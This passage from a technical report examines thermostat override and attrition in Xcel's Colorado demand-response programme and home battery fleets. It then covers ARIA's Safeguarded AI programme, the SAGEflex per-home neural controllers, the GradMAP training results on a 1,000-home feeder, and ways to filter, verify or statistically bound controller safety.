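Most of the saving comes in the third step. Suppose it is 95°F outside, the normal setting is 74°F, and C/U in the earlier heating model is 10 hours. After the setting rises to 78°F, the air conditioner stays off for 10 × ln(21/17), or 2.1 hours. It then needs 17/21 of its normal power, so the saving falls from 100% to 19%. Cooling the home to 72°F beforehand extends the off period to 3 hours, while heat from sunshine and appliances shortens it. A six-hour event therefore saves much less power in its later hours, even if no household overrides it.

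Households can drop out of the response in several ways.

| What happens | Effect on the response | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the temperature during an event | The saving stops partway through | The rest of the event |
| Someone opts out before the event starts | The home saves nothing | One event |
| The thermostat loses its internet connection | The command never arrives, and the household may not know | Until it reconnects |
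| The household quits, moves or replaces the thermostat | The operator has one device fewer | Permanently, unless someone enrols again |

Lost connections can matter as much as deliberate overrides. In South Australia's trial of flexible export limits, inverters could communicate for only about 89% of daylight hours.

### Override and attrition rates in Colorado

Public Service Company of Colorado's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) gives the results of the consultancy Guidehouse's evaluation of the programme in summer 2020, when Xcel called 15 events. After three of the events, Guidehouse emailed a survey to 2,006 randomly chosen participants, and 220 replied. Only 97 of them knew that an event had taken place, and about 43 of those had overridden it. This means about 20% of respondents overrode an event, assuming that nobody did so without knowing about it.

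Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 14% to 25%. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because people who had an uncomfortable evening may have been more likely to reply. If no nonrespondents had overridden the event, the rate would be only 2%. Thermostat records would be much better evidence.

Guidehouse also surveyed 83 participants on a hot day without an event. About 34% reported a change in comfort, compared with 55% after real events, and 16% thought Xcel had called an event that day. Some of the discomfort people blamed on the programme must therefore have had other causes.

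Peak temperatures on the three event days were all between 96 and 98°F, so the surveys cannot show how override changes with heat. They suggest that long or repeated events are unpopular. The third survey followed a six-hour event held one day after another six-hour event. Participants rated their satisfaction with its length at 4.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.0 and 6.4 for the two four-hour events. Only 25 people rated the third event, and the results cannot separate the effect of its length from that of repetition. Satisfaction is also only a rough guide to who will override.

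Most people who overrode an event noticed it because their home got warmer, not because of a notification. Guidehouse therefore thought more advance notice would not greatly increase overrides and might reduce them, since people could prepare. In April 2022, four months before the lockout, Xcel's subsidiary had promised to improve how it told customers about events.

Xcel paid customers $25 a year regardless of how many events they completed. Over 15 events, that came to $1.67 each, which is a weak reason to stay in a hot house. When South Dakota's regulator asked why Xcel should pay customers who could opt out, the company replied that it would track opt-outs and could change the terms for customers who abused the opt-out (Xcel Energy, *Data Request No. 1-22*, 2019). Colorado Springs Utilities, a neighbouring utility, links its $25 credit to successful participation in each season (*Program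 Terms and Conditions*). To measure the effect of payment, a utility would have to offer different amounts to similar households.

Few customers quit the programme. Of 13,700 devices enrolled over four years, 12,623 remained in autumn 2020, and Guidehouse put average attrition at 4% a year. This average makes retention look better than it was, because two-thirds of the devices had joined within the past year. Attrition was 9% a year among devices that had joined the year before that, and 30% of the first year's small group had left. Customers rarely gave a useful reason for leaving, although ten cited discomfort.

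An operator can plan for attrition more easily than for override, because it usually knows which devices have left before it calls the next event.

### Independent and correlated overrides

Suppose an aggregator controls 10,000 thermostats, each of which saves 1 kW if nobody overrides it. If each household independently has a 20% chance of overriding, the expected saving is 8,000 kW, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 40 kW. The aggregator could promise 7,850 kW and almost never fall short.

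Households are unlikely to be independent, because they share the same weather. If the override rate itself moves between 10% and 40%, the response ranges from 9,000 down to 6,000 kW. When each thermostat is worth 1 kW, the variance of the response is

σ² = n E[q(1 − q)] + n² Var(q)

where n is the number of homes, q is the override rate on a given day, and E is the average over days. The first term comes from individual choices and the second from changes that affect everyone. The table compares a fixed rate of 25% with a rate that is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 40%.

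| Homes | Average response | Standard deviation, fixed rate | Standard deviation, moving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 kW | 4.3 kW (6%) | 9.6 kW (13%) |
| 10,000 | 7,500 kW | 43 kW (0.6%) | 867 kW (12%) |
| 1,000,000 | 750,000 kW | 433 kW (0.06%) | 86,600 kW (12%) |

When the override rate varies, adding homes beyond the first few hundred hardly reduces the percentage error. In the formula used earlier for heaters, this variation equals a correlation of only 0.04 between any two homes. A survey of 220 people after three similar days could not detect that correlation.

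The aggregator can reduce the uncertainty by learning how the override rate depends on weather. If it knows that 35% to 40% of households will override on a very hot day, it can expect between 6,000 and 6,500 kW. But people also react to things besides weather, such as a third event in a row or an angry post that thousands of neighbours share. The override rate may also be highest on the hottest days, when the grid most needs the response.

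A guarantee that covers everything households are allowed to do is much weaker. In 2019, South Dakota's regulator asked Xcel Energy whether all participants could opt out at the same time. Xcel answered that they could, except during mandatory events (*Data Request No. 2-5*, 2019). The guaranteed response to a non-mandatory event is therefore zero, however many thermostats are enrolled. A probabilistic guarantee can be above zero, but it depends on an assumption about how much the override rate can change.

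### Home batteries

Battery owners have less reason to override than thermostat owners because their homes stay cool and the lights stay on. However, they lose stored energy that they might want later in the evening or during a power cut. Xcel's battery pilot in Colorado had 150 customers and had dispatched their batteries 64 times by September 2022. A thermostat programme that called as many events would probably lose many of its members.

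Some battery fleets are now large enough to matter to a whole state. *Sunrun and Tesla deliver record 580MW to California grid amid heatwave* (Bonner, 2026) reports that California's home batteries supplied more than 580 MW on the evening of 9 September 2026. Because this was a record, it exceeded their output in a large test in July 2025.

*GMP's growing stored energy network delivered $6M in savings* (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026) reports that the Vermont utility Green Mountain Power reduced peak demand by 90 MW in July 2026. The utility had 53 MW of home batteries, so at least 37 MW of the reduction must have come from its utility-scale batteries.

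*More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that Australia's largest dispatch so far involved more than 7,000 home batteries during a heatwave in December 2026. At 5 kW each, they could have supplied about 35 MW. The fleet equals only about 1% of the batteries installed under the federal subsidy.

These figures show that home batteries can deliver a lot of power, but their reliability depends on how much the companies had promised. An output of 580 MW would be 97% of a 600 MW commitment but less than 75% of an 800 MW one. To judge reliability, a grid operator also needs results from every event, including those that nobody announced.

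Batteries in a fleet can fail together even if their owners never intervene, as happened in South Australia in November 2022 because of a shared protection setting. Owners may also act at the same time, for example by saving their stored energy when forecasters predict a storm.

### Firm response or a household safeguard

There is a reasonable case for the Colorado lock. If a shortage gets worse, the operator may have to cut power to whole neighbourhoods, and a home held at 79°F is better off than one with no electricity. Customers had also accepted payment under terms that allowed the lock.

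But the lock probably gained Xcel very little. If each of the 22,190 thermostats cut demand by 1 kW, and 20% to 40% of customers would otherwise have overridden theirs, the lock preserved between 4.4 and 8.9 MW of reduction. *Xcel Energy Colorado DR Study* (Hledik, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) put the company's total capacity to reduce demand at 495 MW, or 7% of its peak, which implies a peak of about 7,100 MW. The lock therefore reduced peak demand by roughly 0.1%. Even that could help in a severe shortage, and a much larger programme would gain more.

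The main argument for override is that a controller has little information about the people in a home. Someone may be ill or have a newborn, or the air conditioner may be failing. A proof that the grid stays within its limits doesn't account for these conditions. Override lets the household correct the controller when its model of the home is wrong, and a lock prevents that correction on the hottest days, when a mistake is most dangerous.

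An aggregator can let households keep the override and promise less power per thermostat. To supply 8,000 kW even when 40% of households override, it needs 13,333 thermostats instead of 10,000. At Xcel's rates, the extra 3,333 would cost about $333,000 in joining credits, plus about $83,000 a year. That is a modest cost for a firmer response, but the response still depends on the override rate not exceeding 40%.

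Paying households for what they deliver would give them a reason to stay in an event. Green Mountain Power estimated that its 90 MW reduction saved $6 million in one peak hour, or $67 per kilowatt. Xcel pays $25 a year for a thermostat. The savings figure is a utility's own estimate from a different market, but it suggests that some programmes could afford to pay more. However, the company would have to estimate how much power each home would otherwise have used, and a household that needs the money might stay in dangerous heat. Experts cited in *VPP value proposition expands to affordability, reliability and resilience* (Martucci, 2026) call for strong customer protections and robust payment and metering.

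Shorter events reduce the need to override. Guidehouse advised Xcel to limit events to four hours and avoid consecutive days, rotating between groups of customers if necessary. Colorado Springs Utilities already limits its adjustments to four degrees and four hours, according to EnergyHub, which runs the programme for it. Dividing 10,000 thermostats into two groups for three hours each would halve the number in use at any time, and the first group's demand would rebound when the second took over. The saving would fall by less than half, however, because a thermostat in the earlier example delivers most of its saving in the first two hours.

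Guidehouse also suggested a temperature threshold, which could make a lock less dangerous. The thermostat could, for instance, end the event whenever the home reached 82°F (28°C), whatever the utility had ordered. An operator could include this rule in its model and estimate from the weather how many homes would reach the threshold. But no single temperature is safe for everyone, so people with medical needs would still have to be able to override the lock.

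Customers could also choose between a voluntary contract and one that pays more but doesn't allow override. Xcel put voluntary and mandatory events into one programme, and some customers learned about the mandatory ones only when they could not change the temperature. Canary Media's *What kind of virtual power plant would you choose?* reports that about 200 households in California are helping to design virtual power plants around their own needs.

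Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 households chose the contract without override. If 40% of the others overrode, the response would be 6,800 kW instead of 6,000 kW. If all the others overrode, 2,000 kW would remain, provided that the thermostats in the 2,000 households were online and their air conditioners would otherwise have been running.

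## SAGEflex: training controllers for household devices in a guaranteed-safe AI programme

SAGEflex, a research project at the University of Oxford, trains a separate controller for each home, so that homes can act differently and together keep a feeder within its limits. Xcel's thermostat programme, by contrast, sent much the same command to thousands of homes. SAGEflex is part of Safeguarded AI, a programme by the UK research agency ARIA on AI with mathematical safety guarantees.

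In a simulation with 1,000 homes, the trained controllers greatly reduced voltage violations but did not eliminate them, and no proof showed that the controllers were safe. ARIA has since moved the programme's focus to cybersecurity.

### Why ARIA considered grid balancing

The programme's founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed to show that an AI system with a guarantee could outperform existing operations in at least one field. Its first example was balancing electricity grids, which means matching generation to demand from moment to moment.

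Balancing the grid is expensive, so even a small improvement would be valuable. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost for Britain at £7 billion in 2022/3. Dalrymple's *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025) gave a lower figure of over £3 billion a year. Dalrymple argued that operators don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants running and waste renewable energy. An AI controller might need less spare capacity, but he wanted a proof that it would keep voltages and other quantities within bounds.

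In August 2024, ARIA invited proposals for applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £5.4 million for about ten first-phase projects and planned a second phase worth more than £8 million for two to four teams. ARIA hoped an operator would be using one of the resulting systems by 2028.

According to the call, suitable fields should not be hard to measure in detail. The national grid meets this condition fairly well, but a street with few working meters does not. But one of the call's examples, keeping network models up to date as households install solar panels, is difficult largely because the measurements are missing.

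SAGEflex was one of the projects ARIA funded. Its leader, Thomas Morstyn, works on power systems, and his colleague Jakob Foerster specialises in multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn by trial and error to act together. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding for power system* says the industry has not adopted this technique because it lacks safety guarantees. The team planned to write safety specifications, software for training and comparing controllers, and a series of increasingly difficult test problems. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the software was also meant to work with ARIA's "gatekeeper", a system that would let an AI controller act only after checking a proof of its safety.

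### The change of course

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected. He thought that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway and that he would probably not have chosen a winner.

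ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* then announced that there would be no second phase for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Existing projects would continue to their scheduled completion, and ARIA would consider extensions for a few exceptional teams. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

ARIA gave several reasons. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chatbots, when it still seemed possible that developers would keep high-risk models off the open market. ARIA now considers that hope disproved. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient. Dalrymple had also argued that software projects produce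 results sooner, and that power grids and other infrastructure increasingly depend on internet connections that attackers could exploit.

These reasons do not include a failure of guaranteed grid control, and Ammann still names grid balancing as a possible application. But SAGEflex lost its planned route from simulation to a working system. ARIA had excluded verified software from its 2024 call because experts already considered it possible and valuable. ARIA also noted that software needs only a simplified version of the method, because the model of the world is implicit in the specification.

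### One small neural network per home

Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026) tested the project's main published method, GradMAP, on homes that each had one controllable device: a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. Each home had its own neural network, with a single hidden layer of 16 neurons and fewer than 200 adjustable numbers.

Every 15 minutes, the neural network receives eight inputs: the time, the state of the device, the home's other demand minus its solar output, the import price, the export price, the outdoor temperature, the local voltage, and a measure of how urgently the device must charge or heat before the day ends. It outputs a number between −1 and 1 that sets the device's power. For a 5 kW battery, −1 means discharging at 5 kW and 1 means charging at 5 kW.

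The homes do not communicate with one another while the controllers are running, so a lost connection to a central computer would not stop the controllers. They learn to coordinate during training, when one computer simulates all the homes together. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Energy Networks* (2024) describes this combination of central training and local operation as common.

### Training through the power flow

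GradMAP uses the power-flow equations to calculate how a change in each home's power would change the voltages on the feeder. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't use these equations. It tries an action, observes the result and gradually favours actions that worked.

A single home shows how this works. Suppose it exports p watts through 0.4 ohms of resistance, and the supply voltage is 230 V. Its own voltage v must satisfy

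v = 230 + 0.4p / v

The unknown v is on both sides, so a solver has to find it by repeated approximation. At 5,000 W, the answer is 238.4 V. Differentiating both sides at this answer gives the sensitivity without retracing the solver's steps:

dv/dp = (0.4/v) / (1 + 0.4p/v²)

This is about 1.6 V per kilowatt, so if the voltage is too high, the training program can calculate how much a smaller export would help and adjust the neural network towards exporting less. GradMAP does the same with a full three-phase calculation.

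Training minimises a total of the form

average of (cost + Σ λ_r V_r)

where each V_r measures one kind of violation and λ_r is its penalty. There are six kinds, covering the feeder's voltage, the battery's charge during and at the end of the day, the home's temperature during and at the end of the day, and how fast a generator changes its output. The program works as follows:

1. Simulate a batch of 500 days with the current controllers.
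2. Calculate how the total would change if each controller's output changed.
3. Reuse that result for 80 small updates of the neural networks, with an extra penalty if their outputs move too far from the original ones.
4. After ten batches, raise each λ_r in proportion to the violations that remain.
5. Repeat until the penalties have been updated 20 times.

That makes 100,000 simulated days, all based on one year of data. Reusing each calculation made training three to five times faster than the best alternative the researchers tested, and training took 15 minutes on one workstation graphics card. A standard reinforcement-learning method failed to learn effectively with 1,000 homes, which suggests that the physical model helps a lot.

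The physical device enforces some limits whatever the neural network does. For example, a full battery stops charging. The device does not enforce the voltage limit, so a controller can still break it after training if the penalty was too weak or if conditions differ from those in the simulation.

### The test with 1,000 homes

The main test used the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard medium-voltage test network with unbalanced phases. The researchers connected 334 homes with batteries, 333 with heat pumps and 333 with generators. They trained the controllers on 12 months of data, including variable British electricity prices, and tested them on the following January.

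The researchers examined one test day in detail and compared the controllers with others trained without the voltage penalty. The permitted voltage range was 0.95 to 1.05 p.u.

| | Without voltage penalty | With voltage penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Highest voltage, first phase | 1.0810 p.u. | 1.0581 p.u. |
| Highest voltage, second phase | 1.0489 p.u. | 1.0550 p.u. |
| Highest voltage, third phase | 1.0862 p.u. | 1.0595 p.u. |
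| Largest violation | 0.0362 p.u. | 0.0095 p.u. |
| Total cost for the day | $4,452 | $4,724 |

Without the penalty, the controllers discharged batteries and ran generators at high output during the afternoon price peak. The penalty made generators produce less and batteries charge more at difficult times. It cut the largest violation by 74% and raised the cost by 6%, or about 27 cents per home. GradMAP minimises the total cost without allocating it among homes, so some homes could bear much more of the increase than others.

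After training, the voltage exceeded its limit on all three phases. Training removed most of the violation on the first and third phases but created a new one on the second, which had been within the limit before. One possible reason is that the penalty counts only the worst voltage anywhere on the feeder at each moment, so a smaller violation elsewhere adds nothing to it.

Over all 31 days of January, the controllers cost about 12% less than a simple baseline with idle batteries, steady indoor temperatures and generators at full power. Their voltage violations were among the lowest of the methods compared. January is a useful test of heating, but it provides little evidence about performance on sunny days with low demand, when rooftop solar is most likely to push voltages too high.

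GradMAP also assumes that whoever trains the controllers has a correct model of the feeder, including the phase each home is connected to. The main test leaves out the low-voltage cables between the feeder and the homes. Zhou and colleagues also ignore limits on line current, because they expect voltage to be the tighter constraint on most distribution networks, but they say current limits would be easy to add. The street in the charger example would need those limits, because ten cars overloaded a cable there.

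### Filtering unsafe commands

The published controllers let the voltage exceed 1.05 p.u. in the model itself, so no valid proof could show that they always respect that limit. One remedy is to leave the neural networks unchanged and put a filter between each network and its device. The filter passes safe commands and replaces unsafe ones with the nearest safe command. A proof then has to cover only the filter. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) cites several methods of this kind, often called shielding, including one for voltage control with solar panels and batteries.

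The simplest filter is an export limit like those in South Australia. In the earlier example of two homes on different phases, the robust limit was 4.0 kW each. If both neural networks requested 5 kW, separate filters would reduce each request to 4.0 kW. A central filter that received both requests could allow them, because the two exports partly offset each other, but it would need reliable communication, a requirement GradMAP is designed to avoid.

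A filter must also consider the later effects of an action. Suppose the 100 heaters in the earlier example share a transformer that can supply 240 kW, and a controller switches them all off for an hour. This lowers the load immediately, so it passes any check of present conditions. But when the heaters are released, the load would rebound to 291 kW. To prevent this overload, the filter would have to end the pause after about 45 minutes.

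Dalrymple's 2024 plan handles such delayed effects by having a verifier check, before each action, that a simple backup controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over. The proof works by induction because the backup can keep the system safe at the start, and the verifier allows only actions that preserve this ability. For the heaters, the backup could let every thermostat run normally. The verifier would then reject a longer pause because the thermostats would overload the transformer when they resumed.

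### Proving that a range of inputs is safe

The second approach is to prove something about the neural networks themselves. Suppose a simplified battery controller uses only the local voltage x and the electricity price y, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and charges the battery at this share of its maximum power:

tanh(3x − 2y − 0.5)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and a larger input always gives a larger output. If x is between 0.8 and 1 and y is between 0.2 and 0.4, the number in brackets is at least 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1 and at most 2.1, so the battery will charge at between 80% and 97% of its maximum power. Calculating these two limits is enough to cover every combination of voltage and price in those ranges.

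A verifier could bound the outputs of all 1,000 GradMAP controllers in a similar way, since each one is so small. Turning those bounds into a useful limit on voltage is harder. For instance, all the homes receive the same price, and a proof that leaves this out would include impossible cases in which half of them respond to a high price and half to a low one. It might fail because of those cases. The verifier can avoid this by dividing the possible prices, times and temperatures into small ranges and checking each combination separately.

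The proof also has to cover the controllers' behaviour over time, because their actions change the voltage, which is one of their inputs, and the charge in a battery depends on everything the controller did earlier in the day. The shape restriction that Yuan and colleagues used can help prove that voltages settle, but not that they stay within limits.

If the verifier finds a violation, the designers can add that case to the training data and try again, as Dalrymple suggests. They could also train with a stricter limit, such as 1.04 p.u., to leave room for small errors. Either change might produce controllers that pass, but each new set would need its own proof.

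### What a clean month would show

A statistical bound needs no analysis of the neural networks. If violations occur on a share p of days, independently of one another, the chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives at least a 5% chance of such a run is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper limit on the violation rate at 95% confidence.

| Clean test days | Highest daily violation rate not ruled out | Equivalent |
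|---|---|---|
| 31 | 9.2% | 34 days a year |
| 365 | 0.8% | 3 days a year |
| 1,092 (3 years) | 0.27% | 1 day a year |
| 10,950 (30 years) | 0.027% | 1 day in 10 years |

Even if all 31 January days had been free of violations, the test would have ruled out only violation rates above about 9%. Dalrymple mentions that nuclear safety standards often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 years without a failure. A voltage slightly above its limit is far less serious than a nuclear accident, so a network operator could accept a much weaker bound.

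The calculation also assumes that future days resemble the test days. Consecutive January days share weather systems, so 31 of them contain less information than 31 independent days. Simulating thousands more days from the same year of data and the same feeder model cannot reveal an unusual summer or a home on the wrong phase.

### Writing proofs and checking the model

The work needed to write proofs used to be a strong objection to this approach, but it has fallen sharply. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude, working with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such work had historically taken experts years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the proofs at 180 million lines.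 A much simpler program can check them, so nobody has to read them all.

A month earlier, Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It took 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Mathematicians had been working on a formal proof since 2024.

These results do not show that AI can already certify 1,000 neural networks on a feeder, because the software proofs concern whether programs crash, while a feeder combines continuous physics, uncertain demand and learned controllers. Ammann warns that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She suggests training a second function as a certificate, which would be hard to find but much easier to check. One example is a function that behaves like stored energy. If the controller's actions always make it decrease, the system must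 settle.

Software proofs depend on a model too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply to inputs under 64 MB in a modelled environment with a RISC-V processor and Linux. But one processor model can serve for every machine built to the same published design, whereas every feeder needs its own model. The software verifier also has an exact copy of the program, while the verifier of a feeder usually has only the operator's records. In the Milton Keynes trial, barely half of National Grid's existing phase entries matched the survey.

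Suppose a proof shows that a set of controllers keeps every voltage at or below 1.045 p.u. If the real substation voltage is 1% higher than the model assumes, the true voltage could reach about 1.055 p.u., even though the proof is correct. For residential streets, model inaccuracy is therefore probably now a bigger obstacle than the effort of writing proofs.

Proofs that take less work can still help when the model is poor. An operator could repeat the proof whenever its records changed, and retrain the controllers if the proof failed. It could also require the proof to cover every plausible version of the street, such as the 801 sets of phase labels in the earlier example. AI could also improve the records. Dalrymple's original plan included tools to extract data from spreadsheets and drawings and to update models from measurements.

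But a better proof cannot replace missing measurements. In the six-home example, the export limit without phase records would still be 1.5 kW, because all six homes might actually be on one phase.
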